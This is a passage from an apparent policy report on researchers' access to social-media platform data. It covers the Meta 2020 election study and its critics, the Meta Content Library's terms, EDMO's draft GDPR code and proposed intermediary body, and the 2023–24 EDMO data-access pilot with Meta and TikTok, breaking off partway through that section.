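These replies do not address Wagner's objection. He accepted that Meta had kept its word about publication, but he objected that the company set the limits of the academics' freedom and could refuse to take part in another such project. It appears to have done so. Mimizuka and colleagues note that nobody has carried out or even proposed a comparable project since.

The two sides also disagreed about what the results meant. The first papers showed that Facebook's ranking of posts strongly affected what people saw, but that changing it for three months did not measurably change their political attitudes. Clegg wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation. Wagner agreed, saying that no serious researcher had claimed social media alone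 was responsible, and that attitudes are least likely to soften in the last months of an election campaign. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held back after Stroud and Tucker objected. This suggests that the academics had some influence over the company's conduct as well as their own text.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that the 2020 study used a stricter statistical standard than the ordinary, uncorrected one Meta's researchers had used in earlier work crediting Facebook with raising voter turnout. In the experiment where people left the platform, votes for Trump fell by 2.6 percent, with a p-value of 0.015. A difference that large would turn up by chance only about 15 times in 1,000 if leaving had no effect. But a team that tests many outcomes will find a few such differences by luck, so the researchers applied a correction, which raised the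 p-value to 0.076, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The inconsistency is real and makes Facebook look better, but it is weaker evidence against the 2020 study itself, because correcting for many tests is good practice and the academics had the final say on methods.

### The news feed changed during the experiment

A more damaging criticism came a year later. In one of the 2023 papers, Andrew Guess of Princeton and his co-authors compared Facebook's usual news feed, in which an algorithm picks and orders the posts, with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 percent lower for users with the algorithmic feed.

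In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the "usual" feed was atypical at the time because Meta made 63 emergency changes to it around the election. These "break-glass" measures were meant to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and the paper by Guess and his co-authors did not report them. Bagchi and colleagues used the Social Science One links data to look at the year around the experiment and found that the untrustworthy share of news views dropped by about 24 percent after election day. They argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the 40.9 percent.

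The drop began on 3 November, so it overlapped with a little over half of the experiment. If the measures cut the algorithmic feed's untrustworthy share by 24 percent on those days and did not affect the newest-first feed, then without them the algorithmic feed would have shown about 32 percent less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, instead of 41 percent less. This estimate is rough, partly because the two papers define "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated news sites, whereas Guess and his co-authors counted any post by a user with two or more misinformation reports.

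The finding about political attitudes is harder to repair. If Meta had temporarily calmed the algorithmic feed, the experiment compared a newest-first feed with that calmer version, so it cannot rule out that Facebook's usual feed affects people's attitudes. Guess and his co-authors had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but readers did not know that Facebook had switched systems partway through.

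*Science* responded with an editorial titled "Context matters in social media". According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal, the editors wrote that the emergency measures might have affected the paper's conclusions. The argument continued in an exchange with two of the project's academics, in which *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures.

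Registering the study in advance committed the academics to a plan, but it did not prevent this problem because Meta had not committed to keeping its product the same or recording the changes. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company could, in principle, improve its algorithm whenever it knew that researchers were measuring it. They do not show that Meta did this, and the company had an obvious alternative reason to act in November 2020. Academics outside the project measured the problem without Meta's involvement, by testing the project's results against the dataset that the earlier intermediary had obtained.

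### The archive that took the study's data

Facebook had promised that other researchers could check the results using de-identified data. In July 2023, the University of Michigan began offering these data through its Social Media Archive (SOMAR), according to *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available* (ICPSR, 2023). SOMAR is part of the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), a long-standing archive of social science data.

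The University of Michigan both hosts the election data and vets the researchers who apply to use it. According to SOMAR, the lead researcher must have a doctorate or other terminal degree, work for a university or non-profit research body, and show that she has experience with sensitive data or understands it. She must also submit documents from an ethics committee and a contract signed by her institution. The contract is with the University of Michigan, which will consider changes to it, whereas Facebook had refused to negotiate its own. Most agreements take up to six weeks, and some take three months.

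Approved researchers work in Michigan's secure processing environment, the Virtual Data Enclave. It has no access to the wider internet, and users may not take screenshots or copy text in from outside, according to SOMAR. Before releasing any result, staff check it for anything that could identify a person.

### From form to analysis in the Meta Content Library

Michigan has a much smaller role in the Meta Content Library, the company's searchable collection of public posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. When the library opened, ICPSR vetted every application, and researchers could run automated searches through the API only in ICPSR's enclave. Meta later also offered the API in its own Secure Research Environment. On 8 December 2025, Meta moved the vetting to CASD, a French secure data centre, and the application forms to its own website (Meta, 2025). SOMAR now says that it does not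 manage or review these applications.

Suppose a political scientist wants to trace how a false claim about an election spread through public posts. Under the procedure Meta describes, she fills in a form on Meta's website with her university email address, a link to her staff page, a description of her research and the kinds of data she needs. She says whether the work concerns systemic risks in the EU, and picks either Michigan's enclave or Meta's environment for the API. She then accepts Meta's terms and submits the form.

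CASD takes two to three weeks to check whether an applicant and her project are eligible. It can ask for more information twice, and if the form is still incomplete, she has to start again. After this check, the application returns to Meta for another two to three weeks. Meta's guide calls this stage both "processing" and "review" and gives no criteria for it. Meta then sends her the decision. Her colleagues' applications have to wait until hers succeeds, so a team can easily spend two or three months getting access. Access lasts two years and may be extended for two more.

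If she chose Michigan, she now completes a second form, watches a seven-minute training video and passes a quiz. Since 1 March 2026 she also has to pay. A new team that used the enclave for the full two years would owe $9,904, while Meta's environment costs nothing. Meta's *Secure computing platforms* sets out other differences:

| | Michigan's enclave | Meta's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $371 a month, plus $1,000 to set up | Free |
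| Taking results out | Michigan's staff review every file | Automatic for code and charts, but not for tables or summary statistics; Meta planned a further review service for early 2026 |
| Posts that users have since deleted | Researchers remove them every 180 days and certify that they have done so | Meta wipes saved output and files on the first of each month |

Both systems exempt approved projects on systemic risks in the EU from the deletion rules. Bruns writes that, for everyone else, the monthly deletion severely obstructs research that follows events over time. He also found Michigan's enclave exceptionally slow from outside the United States and describes Meta's as a vast improvement. Researchers therefore have reasons of both price and speed to choose the system that Meta runs itself.

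A researcher with access to the library can retrieve up to 500,000 records in any seven days. Meta's *Frequently asked questions* explains that a post shows a view count only if it has had more than 100 views, and that the count can be 17 days out of date. She can find out how often a false story appeared on people's screens, but not who those people were or what they did next. The library therefore can't supply the table of individual users and links needed to answer a question about causes. She may publish without showing Meta the manuscript if her paper uses only library data.

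### What the terms leave to Meta

Meta kept the final decision even after it handed the vetting to Michigan and then to CASD. The terms that Meta (2025) updated on the day of the switch allow research only for a purpose that Meta authorises "in its sole discretion". Meta can change the terms, and it can end a researcher's access at any time "for any or no reason". Researchers must cover Meta's losses from claims arising from a breach, and the contract's cap on damages does not apply to breaches of data protection or confidentiality. A university's lawyers might reasonably hesitate to accept these liability terms.

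Meta also makes no promise that the data are accurate or complete. Such disclaimers are common in software contracts, but here it leaves nobody responsible for checking what Meta puts into the library, because CASD reviews only proposals and Michigan reviews only results. The terms also make it harder for researchers to check the data themselves, because they forbid scraping the research tools and combining Meta's data with other data without permission.

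The library was unpopular even while Michigan still vetted applications independently. In the survey by Mimizuka and colleagues, conducted during that period, only four respondents already had access, and 12 gave problems with the application as a reason for not applying. NetLab UFRJ's *The Data Transparency Crisis*, from a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, calls the approval process arbitrary and the library a poorly performing tool.

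### How much of the public record is missing

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested how complete two research tools are, Meta's library and TikTok's equivalent. They set up artificial accounts that browsed political content on Instagram during the 2024 US election and on TikTok during the early 2025 German election. Software recorded everything the platforms sent to those accounts, more than 4,000 posts in total. Bekavac and Mayer then looked for the same posts through the research tools.

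Across the two platforms, up to about half of the public content was missing from the library, as were up to about 83 percent of the accompanying details. For one Instagram post, the platform sent 236 pieces of information to an ordinary user's browser, but a researcher could get only 100 of them through the library's API and 14 through its search page. Some of the 236 are internal labels that would not interest a social scientist, but the missing posts are a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what voters saw.

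The Instagram figures are less certain than the TikTok ones. Meta replaces each post's ID with a different one in the library, so Bekavac and Mayer had to match posts by other means and check doubtful cases by hand. Both companies have also changed what they include since the searches, which ran from March to June 2025. Still, the European Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data.

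### What an observer, an archive and a commission can each do

Unlike King and Persily, who had helped build the dataset they were meant to vouch for, Wagner did not need the project to succeed, so he could praise the papers and reject the arrangement in the same article. But he published two and a half years after the feed experiment ended, when his criticisms could only help the next group of academics negotiate.

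Michigan can act sooner, but its powers are over researchers. It can turn down an applicant for the election data or refuse to release a table that might identify someone, but it cannot make Meta add missing posts. Social Science One's commission had the broadest role of the three because it chose the projects and could question Facebook's staff about the data, but it could not make Facebook deliver the data either. Meta could also decide whether each arrangement continued, and it replaced Michigan as reviewer for the Content Library but kept the library.

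An archive is in a stronger position when it holds its own copy of the data. Michigan stores the election study's data and grants access under its own contract with each researcher's university, so a scholar who wants to recheck the study's papers applies to Michigan, not Meta. For the Content Library, Michigan supplies only a secure workspace connected to Meta's API. If Meta closed the library, as it closed CrowdTangle, researchers using the workspace would lose access to the posts.

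## The European Digital Media Observatory's draft code and proposed intermediary body

Social Science One spent much of its first twenty months negotiating with Facebook over what privacy law allowed, and the 2020 election study avoided part of the problem by asking Americans for their consent. Neither approach helped later researchers or other companies. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) tried to settle the legal question for all platforms by drafting rules that a privacy regulator could approve. The group that drafted the rules came to think that an independent body should also be set up to apply them.

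### Why EDMO turned to a privacy code

The GDPR already makes several allowances for research. A company that collected data for another purpose may normally share them for research, because the law presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose. Researchers may keep personal data for longer than others can, and may refuse an erasure request that would seriously damage their study. These allowances depend on "appropriate safeguards", but the GDPR does not specify which safeguards would be enough for a social media platform's records. National laws add further conditions, which the group summarizes for ten countries in about fifty pages.

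A platform's lawyers therefore have to guess whether sharing data with researchers is legal. A platform that followed a code approved for this purpose by a data protection authority could be much more confident of staying within the law. The group hoped that an approved code would also help researchers outside the EU. Under the GDPR, merely letting someone in another country view data remotely can count as a transfer, which needs its own legal basis, and the code could provide one.

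### Twelve members and a text without legal force

In November 2020 EDMO asked publicly whether a code would be useful and whether it was the right organisation to lead the work. Researchers, platforms and civil society groups answered yes to both. EDMO then set up a group of twelve under Rebekah Tromble, a political communication scholar at George Washington University. Seven members, including Tromble, came from universities and research institutes. Two came from Access Now and the Future of Privacy Forum, which both work on digital rights and privacy.

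Of the other three, Andrew Gruen worked for Meta, Clement Wolf for Google and Solomon Messing for Twitter. Messing had firsthand experience of the problem because his team at Facebook had built the links dataset for Social Science One. AWO, a data rights agency, wrote the legal briefings and drafted the text with Tromble.

The result appeared on 31 May 2022 in EDMO's *Report of the European Digital Media Observatory's Working Group on Platform-to-Researcher Data* (2022). A majority of the members approved publication, and all twelve supported the proposed next steps. Tromble stressed in her covering note that the code was only a draft. It lacked three things that the GDPR requires before anyone can rely on a code:

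- **An owner.** Some organisation has to put the code forward and maintain it. An industry's trade association usually does this, but no association represented both platforms and researchers.
- **A monitoring body.** Someone with relevant expertise must check that signatories follow the code, and a data protection authority must accredit that body. Nobody had set one up.
- **Approval.** At least one data protection authority has to adopt the code. None had.

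Others besides EDMO have found these conditions hard to meet. Hans-Bredow-Institut's *The DSA highlights codes of conduct* notes that the strict monitoring rules lead some developers of GDPR codes to give up halfway through or near the end.

### Preparing a proposal

Part I of the draft explains the law, and Part II turns it into a procedure that platforms and researchers can follow.

The procedure is open only to "qualifying research". The project must aim to add to society's knowledge, and the organisation behind it must do non-profit research as one of its main purposes. The organisation must disclose its funding and may not give privileged access to the results to a funder that controls it. Law enforcement, intelligence and national security bodies are ineligible. A study that fails these tests may still count as research under the GDPR, but the parties would have to work out for themselves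 how the law applies.

The platform first publishes a codebook for each dataset it might share. The codebook must list the variables, the approximate number of people in the data, and the countries they live in. It must also explain how complete and accurate the dataset is, and what errors the platform may have introduced when it disguised people's identities. Where possible, the platform should offer a choice of detail, such as age range instead of year of birth. It should also let researchers ask about data that no codebook mentions, since outsiders cannot know everything a company records.

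The researcher then writes a proposal around a Data Needs and Management Plan. In the plan, she must name the research question that makes each item of personal data she requests necessary. She also lists any outside data she will add and any new data her analysis will create. She scores the risk and chooses safeguards to match. Her university's data protection officer must approve the plan in writing and review it at least once a year. A researcher who doesn't yet know what she is looking for may apply for exploratory work, but she must justify it and start with as little data as possible.

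Two panels also review the proposal. The first has at least three people with expertise in research ethics, who consider matters such as consent, risks to children and harm to the researchers. The draft provisionally sets the second at two or more people, who judge whether the methods suit the research questions and whether the team is competent to use them. They are not supposed to argue about fine points of technique. The university can organise both panels or use an outside body, and the platform receives only certificates of approval.

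### Scoring the risk

The researcher scores her project on two scales. The first is whether people would reasonably expect anyone to use their data this way. A politician who posts to thousands of followers on Twitter expects strangers to read the post. Someone who sets up a public Facebook group for a family reunion probably does not, even though anyone can open it, so technical settings are only a starting point. EDMO cites a 2021 Pew Research Center survey in which a substantial number of US Twitter users with public accounts believed their accounts were private.

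The second scale measures the possible impact on people's rights, including the impact if someone stole the data or misused the results. Researchers must consider whether the data, alone or combined with other data, could reveal information that the GDPR specially protects, such as a person's health, religion or political opinions.

The two scales produce four categories, from A (highest risk) to D (lowest). The group gave more weight to impact, so a project that people would expect but that has a serious potential impact ranks as riskier than a surprising project with little impact. Each category above D mostly adds to the safeguards of the category below it.

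| Category | Would people expect it? | Possible impact | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, low risk | Yes | Low | No more personal data than the study needs; ethical and methodological review |
| C, medium risk | No | Low | Password protection and encrypted transfers; the platform should normally provide a restricted API from which researchers can download data |
| B, medium risk | Yes | High | As for C, plus encrypted storage and either two-step login or a secure private connection |
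| A, high risk | No | High | The platform must provide a clean room, which researchers may leave only with their results |

In one of the group's examples, a university team wants to know when and how people bring politics into conversations about entertainment. It asks a platform for public posts about celebrities. The posts are public and the subject is harmless, so the project looks close to Category D.

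But the team also expects the answer to depend on each user's political views, which the platform has not supplied. It plans to estimate them with a computer model, based on the accounts each user follows. Someone who posted about a singer would probably not expect a university to label her a conservative, so the project fails on the first scale. It also fails on the second, because political opinions have special protection and a leaked list of them could harm the people on it. The label counts as personal data even if it is wrong. The project therefore moves from the bottom category to the top one, although the team has not asked for any more data.

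The team now has to keep the labels in a clean room or in a locked room with monitored, offline computers. If the university has neither, the work has to stay on the platform's system. A team that only counted how often entertainment posts mention politicians could probably avoid these restrictions.

The example is persuasive because the score depends on what researchers will do with the data, which a platform cannot know when it writes the codebook. But the scheme has no numerical thresholds, and sensible people could score the same project differently. When EDMO later tested the procedure, it judged that pseudonymised records of individual Facebook users' activity, including the links they had viewed, would probably be medium risk. The records contained no specially protected data, and Meta had grouped details such as age into broad bands. Yet the links a person views can reveal her politics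 about as well as the accounts she follows, so a cautious lawyer might have chosen Category A. The choice matters because medium-risk data can normally go to the researcher's own university, whereas Category A data cannot leave the clean room.

### Stricter rules for researchers than for platforms

The draft sets stricter requirements for protecting data than for ensuring their accuracy. Researchers must encrypt sensitive files, restrict access to them and destroy within 90 days any personal data they do not need. Platforms must publish codebooks and provide clean rooms for high-risk work. But it only recommends that platforms let anyone audit the process that produces a dataset.

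The draft code recommends a good audit, in which qualified researchers would inspect the software that builds the dataset and check what it does with test records. For data that change over time, the platform would repeat the audit at regular intervals of no less than six months and report the findings to everyone who had used the data. Such an audit might have exposed the error that left about half of US users out of the Facebook links data. If auditors had put in some invented users with no political leaning, those users would presumably have been missing from the results. However, because the audit is only recommended, a company could comply fully with the draft code without ever carrying one out.

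The group also left minimum cybersecurity requirements for later. It had considered requiring universities to meet an international standard, but IT staff at universities in Europe and the US said that no single standard prevailed and that certification would often be too expensive.

### Two methods the group did not recommend

The group considered two ways of protecting people that would have made much of this procedure unnecessary. It recommended neither, though the draft does not forbid them.

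The first was the HathiTrust Research Center's system, in which researchers send in code and receive only the output. HathiTrust has to keep copyrighted books from leaking, and many of its users want to count words across millions of pages, which they can do without seeing each page. The group concluded that the system would seriously endanger both independence and integrity in platform research, where people need to explore the data and correct their code. The academics on Meta's 2020 election study worked under a milder version of this restriction, in which Meta's staff ran the code on individual users' records while the academics watched.

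The second was differential privacy, the method of adding random noise that Facebook used for the links data. Besides the limits on the number of analyses and the trouble with small datasets, EDMO objected that researchers could not exactly replicate an earlier study because the noise changes with every analysis. Another team might get a somewhat different answer and cast doubt on a sound result.

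This objection is only partly right, because it applies to systems that add fresh noise each time a researcher asks a question. Facebook added the noise before it released the links data, so researchers with the same version have the same numbers and can reproduce each other's work exactly. However, the problem with small groups applied fully to Facebook's data, and differential privacy suits totals much better than the individual records the working group wanted researchers to have. The working group was therefore probably right to look for another approach.

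### The platform reviews the proposal

In the last step before signing a data sharing agreement, the researcher sends her proposal to the platform. The platform's staff check that the project and institution qualify, read the data plan and raise any questions about the risk score and safeguards. If they are satisfied, the two sides sign the agreement, for which EDMO later published a model. Part II sets no deadline for the platform's answer and gives the researcher no way to appeal.

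The group tried to keep this review narrow by showing platforms only an outline of the methods and requiring them to accept the two panels' certificates. But a company would still decide whether a study of its own conduct counted as proper research and whether the study's safeguards were good enough. A platform that disliked a project could keep asking questions about data security instead of openly rejecting it.

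The review also created a legal problem for the platforms. The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data. Two parties that decide together are joint controllers and share the responsibility. The draft assumes that the researcher is the sole controller for her analysis, and the platform's review had to stay narrow partly so that the platform could show this. The more closely it examined a project and the more changes it requested, the harder it would be to deny that it shared in the decisions. EDMO wrote in its 2023 paper that reviews by platforms probably increase their legal liability.

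A platform could not safely skip the review either, because it needed to know that the GDPR's research exemptions applied before it shared any data. With an independent reviewer, researchers would no longer need approval from the company they were studying, and the company could rely on a certificate without taking part in the decision. All twelve members supported creating such a body, although their mandate did not include designing one.

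### Meta's and Twitter's letters

Meta and Twitter, but not Google, attached letters to the report. Both praised the work and wanted the independent body, but thought the draft was unfinished.

Meta wanted the code to divide legal responsibilities clearly between companies and researchers and to define who could apply. It also wanted data protection authorities to approve the code, and the intermediary body to be written into it. The body would check both sides, so that companies would not have to judge the merit of research and universities would not have to inspect companies' codebooks and data systems. Meta described these measures as support for "voluntary data sharing", and an approved code would have made sharing safer for the company without requiring it to share anything.

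Twitter's objections were more specific. It thought the law on specially protected data was still very uncertain, and expected much social research to involve such data. The group's own example about celebrities suggests Twitter was right to expect this. Twitter also asked for further privacy rules, like the list of prohibited uses in its developer agreements.

Another objection concerned how long platforms keep data. The draft suggested that they keep records researchers were likely to want, such as those from elections, wars and other crises. Twitter replied that researchers usually also need data from quiet periods for comparison, so the advice would be hard to reconcile with the law's limits on storage. This is a strong point, because measuring how a crisis changed people's behaviour requires records from before it began.

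Twitter also worried that the definition of a research organisation would admit groups whose real purpose was advocacy. Tromble defended the broad wording in *Working Group Publishes New Draft Code for Researcher Access to Platform Data* (Hendrix, 2022). She said the group had wanted to be as inclusive as the GDPR allowed, but that the law's exemption covers scientific and historical research, not journalism. Its requirements on methods and institutions set a fairly high bar even for universities. Twitter's concern was legitimate, but a rule against influencing public opinion would be hard to apply fairly because much useful research on social media is meant to change policy.

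Twitter described its commitment to researchers' access as steadfast, the year before it ended free academic use of its API.

Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum wrote a third letter. She called the draft the most thorough treatment of the subject she knew of, and thought it moved the debate forward whether or not it became a code.

### From ten functions to six

The 2022 group listed ten functions for the body. In May 2023 EDMO set up a second group, also chaired by Tromble, to design it. Google, Meta, TikTok and Microsoft each had a representative among the sixteen members, but Twitter did not. Another member was the head of CASD, the French data centre that later took over vetting for the Meta Content Library. The second group reduced the list to six core functions.

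| Core function in 2023 | How it compares with the 2022 list |
|---|---|
| Vet researchers and review their plans | Combines three earlier functions; the body could now accredit universities and others to do this work |
| Review codebooks and data | The earlier version covered codebooks and platforms' risk scores; the new one adds possible audits of the data |
| Bring researchers together to say which data they need most | Replaces earlier functions on finding new needs and turning them into datasets |
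| Mediate disputes between researchers and platforms | New |
| Own the code and arrange for someone to monitor compliance | The earlier version covered ownership only |
| Advise regulators | The first group had mentioned this but did not list it as a function |

The core functions no longer included a public register of approved projects, through which users could also have exercised their privacy rights. The group said the body might take on other work later.

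The additions address weaknesses in the earlier arrangements. Social Science One had no separate process for complaints, and it had promised to certify Facebook's data but had no auditors. The new body could have heard appeals from researchers whom a platform had cut off, and complaints from platforms that researchers had broken the rules. Its audits would have checked whether data were complete, representative and fit for purpose. But the paper commits the body only to reviewing codebooks, while audits are something it "may" do.

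Accreditation would also have avoided the second approval that Philip Howard had objected to at Social Science One. Under EDMO's plan, a university whose reviews met the common standards could approve its own researchers' projects. Researchers at small universities and civil society groups, which often have no such review system, could go directly to the body. An accredited university has some interest in seeing its staff succeed, so the arrangement depends on the body periodically checking universities' decisions. The paper does not describe how the body would do this.

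The proposed intermediary body has a similar weakness. It might approve a project, mediate when something went wrong and monitor whether everyone had followed the code, in which case it would partly be judging its own decisions. The group recognised the general problem and promised independent review of the body's conduct, with sanctions where necessary. It also left open the option of appointing an outside monitor, which seems safer.

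### Funding and the risk of capture

The second group also set out principles for the body. It wrote that powerful outside institutions should not have undue influence over the body's decisions and that no contributor or client should control it through money. Trustees would represent the general public, not a region or an interest group. The body would publish its main financial documents and the reasoning behind its decisions. Platforms and researchers would both have a say in how it worked, and it would help poorly funded institutions take part.

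These are sensible aims, but the paper does not explain how to achieve them. It gives no budget, no limit on any one contributor's share and no rule about who appoints the trustees. It mentions "clients" and says the body should be commercially viable, which suggests that the group was considering fees, but it does not specify who would pay them. Charging researchers would work against the aim of helping poorer institutions, while charging platforms would make the body depend on the companies whose datasets it audited. Eight foundations had paid for Social Science One to avoid that dependence, and they withdrew when Facebook failed to deliver the data. The group promised recommendations on governance and finance in a final report.

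### Commitment 27

For a time, the platforms seemed likely to fund the proposed body. The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, which is separate from EDMO's draft code, is a set of voluntary promises by technology companies, advertisers, fact-checkers and others. In Commitment 27 of the 2022 version, companies promised to give researchers data by "developing, funding, and cooperating with" an independent body that could vet researchers and their proposals. The companies behind Google Search, YouTube, TikTok, Bing, LinkedIn, Facebook and Instagram signed up to this commitment, and EDMO cited it when it launched the second group.

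eucrim's *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation* quotes Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, complaining before a June 2023 meeting that the code's signatories were moving too slowly in areas including "independent access to data".

The commitment was also easy to leave because, as the European Commission explained, signatories chose which commitments to accept. When the Commission published their updated choices in January 2025, every platform had dropped Commitment 27, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. The average service had signed up to 7.5 of the 14 measures on research in 2022, but only 3.5 by 2025.

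The timing is suggestive because the voluntary code was about to become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The change took effect on 1 July 2025, according to disinfocode.eu's *The Code*. From then on, independent auditors would check each year whether companies had kept their promises. A company that had done little about Commitment 27 could either start paying for the body or withdraw before the audits began.

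The companies may have withdrawn because the DSA was about to give national regulators the job of vetting researchers, and they could reasonably doubt that they also needed to fund a private body to do it. But the DSA procedure covers only research on risks to EU society, whereas EDMO's body was also meant to support voluntary sharing. Democracy Reporting International found the companies' reasons for withdrawing vague or insufficient overall.

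### What became of the body

The second group gave itself six months to decide the body's principles, functions, staffing, budget, legal form and timetable. By November 2023 it had published the principles and functions and promised the rest in a final report, which it planned to work on over the following weeks. EDMO does not appear to have published that report, and no one appears to have set up the body.

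In December 2024, more than a year after the promise, EDMO was still describing the group as preparing for the body. In a trial of the DSA procedure, a scholar had filled the body's role by organising expert reviews for the regulators. EDMO's web page *Access To Data*, still online in August 2026, also lists creating the body as a future task. The page is weak evidence by itself, because EDMO has evidently not updated it for years. It still lists the statement of principles, published in 2023, as a future priority. The companies' withdrawal from Commitment 27 is stronger evidence, since it removed the only public promise of money for the body.

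The draft code still has no owner, because EDMO had intended the intermediary body to own it, and without an owner nobody can submit it to a data protection authority for approval. The plan relied on companies to fund the body voluntarily, so both the body and the code stalled when the companies withdrew.

### The data protection board's 2026 guidelines

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has since addressed some of the related legal questions in its guidelines on how the DSA and the GDPR fit together, adopted on 17 September 2026. In a section on codes of conduct, the EDPB wants to clarify how codes under the two laws relate, and to involve data protection authorities, "where appropriate", when others draw up codes under the DSA. This matters for documents such as the disinformation code, but it does not bring EDMO's draft, which is a GDPR code, closer to approval.

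The guidelines also leave out the DSA's rules on researcher access. The board received 33 responses to its consultation on an earlier version, and EDPB (2026) records that respondents noticed the omission. The board replied that it would address the subject separately.

In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines on using personal data for scientific research, which are closer to what EDMO's first group was trying to do. The board had first planned them in its 2021 and 2022 work programme. According to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026), they cover academic, public and commercial research, including research that reuses personal data. They do not deal with other EU laws that regulate research. Final guidelines could give platforms much of the legal certainty they had hoped to get from a code, and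 nobody would have to own or monitor them. Platforms and researchers would still need someone to review proposals and check datasets.

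## The 2023–24 European pilot with Meta and TikTok

EDMO had drafted a procedure for sharing platform data and proposed a body to run part of it, but nobody had tried either. In October 2023, after months of preparation, EDMO began a trial with Meta, TikTok and regulators from three countries. The trial used real data and research proposals, but the intermediary body was a mock one and the regulators' decisions had no legal force. When CASD, the French centre that hosted the data, announced its contract with Meta, it said it expected conclusions in early 2024. EDMO published them in December 2024.

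### Who took part

The trial followed the DSA's procedure for vetted researchers seeking non-public data. EDMO wanted to influence the detailed rules for that procedure, which regulators were still drafting. Rebekah Tromble, who had chaired both of EDMO's working groups, also chaired the pilot, and staff from her institute at George Washington University ran it day to day.

Two of the researchers came from the University of Amsterdam and one from the Institut Mines-Télécom in France. Meta and TikTok supplied the data. France, the Netherlands and Ireland each sent their data protection authority and the regulator that was about to become their Digital Services Coordinator. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, had the final say because it is responsible for both companies under the DSA.

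CASD (Centre d'accès sécurisé aux données) has long let researchers log in remotely to its secure processing environment to analyse confidential records on business, finance, education and health. The last participant, a scholar, acted as head of the mock intermediary body and recruited outside experts to review the proposals.

### Two datasets agreed in advance

EDMO negotiated the datasets with the companies before the trial began. It asked for data that could answer questions relevant to policy and the DSA, and for data on individuals instead of totals so that everyone involved would have to deal with the difficult parts of privacy law.

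Meta agreed to supply a version of the Facebook links data that Social Science One had never been able to obtain, with pseudonymised records of individual users instead of noisy totals. Researchers could use it to examine how users' characteristics related to the links they viewed and engaged with.

TikTok offered records of users' complaints about other people's content and the outcome of each complaint. Researchers could have used them to study who complains most, or whether TikTok treats the same kind of complaint differently depending on who makes it. Both companies gave users' characteristics only in broad terms, such as country and ten-year age band.

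Agreeing on the datasets in advance made the pilot possible, but it also means the pilot provides little evidence about what happens when a researcher requests data that a company doesn't want to share. Under the DSA, a researcher starts with a question and requests the data needed to answer it, and the company may object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would expose trade secrets. In the pilot, the researchers had to find questions that the two datasets could answer, and neither company had any reason to contest a request for data it had already offered.

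EDMO used a stricter system than its draft code advised for medium-risk projects like those in the pilot, because it wanted to know whether an outside data centre could replace platforms' own secure environments.

### From Paris and Amsterdam to Dublin

The two teams wrote both applications together. Mines-Télécom led the request for Meta's data and sent it to ARCOM, the French regulator. Amsterdam led the request for TikTok's data and sent it to ACM, the Dutch regulator.

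Each application contained a conflict-of-interest form, a data plan adapted from EDMO's draft code, and proof that the researchers worked for a non-profit research organisation. On the form, the researchers certified that they had no conflicting jobs or financial interests and no dealings with sanctioned states or with any country's military, intelligence or police. They also disclosed that EDMO was paying them a stipend. The data plan included ethical questions beyond privacy, such as whether the findings could harm a particular community.

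The national coordinator first checked that the application was complete, and in one case had to ask for a missing document. It then passed the papers to the head of the mock body, and three reviews took place at the same time:

- The mock body's outside experts considered data protection, ethics and scientific merit.
- The coordinator concentrated on the researchers' affiliation, commercial independence and funding.
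- The national data protection authority looked at the privacy safeguards. The DSA does not require this review, but the participants wanted the authorities' opinion.

The experts' reviews were favourable, so the head of the mock body sent each coordinator an advisory letter supporting the applications and copied the researchers. Both coordinators then approved the applications. One gave the letter considerable weight, while the other did more of the checking itself. They forwarded the papers and their recommendations to Coimisiún na Meán, which began its own review.

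Both applications stalled in Ireland, where the regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, never issued the mock reasoned requests ordering Meta and TikTok to hand over the data. EDMO attributes the delay partly to staff changes and bad timing at the regulator, and partly to data protection authorities that had too little capacity. Those authorities also expected a standard privacy assessment form, which the researchers did not yet have enough information to complete.

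The participants therefore never tested the stage at which a company responds to an order. According to Ginsborg (2024), in *Report on EDMO Workshop on Platform Data Access for Researchers*, Tromble expected that the company would have 15 days to respond and could object. The regulators, the company and the researchers would then negotiate, probably with the intermediary's help.

### A letter opens Meta's data

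The researchers received Meta's data anyway, because Meta had made a private arrangement that did not depend on the Irish regulator. Its contract with CASD contained a "triggering mechanism", as the participants called it, which allowed CASD to give the researchers access once it had a letter from the mock body confirming that the outside reviews were positive.

In the pilot, the intermediary's letter took the place of a regulator's order, whereas under the DSA it would only advise the regulator. The successful part of the trial was therefore voluntary sharing, in which a company agreed beforehand to act on an outsider's judgement. This was still a real concession by Meta. In its Content Library, by contrast, applications go back to the company after CASD has checked them.

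The researchers signed CASD's standard agreements, some of which their institutions had already accepted for other work. Meta did not require a contract with the researchers or their universities, and the researchers preferred not to have one with a company so much more powerful than their employers.

Meta repeatedly refused to show EDMO or the researchers its contract with CASD. Meta and CASD described the trigger in broad terms, but nobody else could check whether other clauses limited what the researchers might analyse or download. Meta also paid CASD for its work on the pilot, according to the company's March 2025 report on its commitments under the EU disinformation code. There is no sign that CASD favoured Meta. Still, outsiders will find it hard to accept a host as independent if it works for the company under secret terms. EDMO recommended that regulators make companies disclose any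 terms in such contracts that could affect approved research.

### TikTok's contract and the researcher who would not sign

TikTok also deposited its data with CASD, but it insisted on a separate agreement with the researchers. The two sides started from EDMO's model agreement and exchanged drafts many times. They had trouble with three points:

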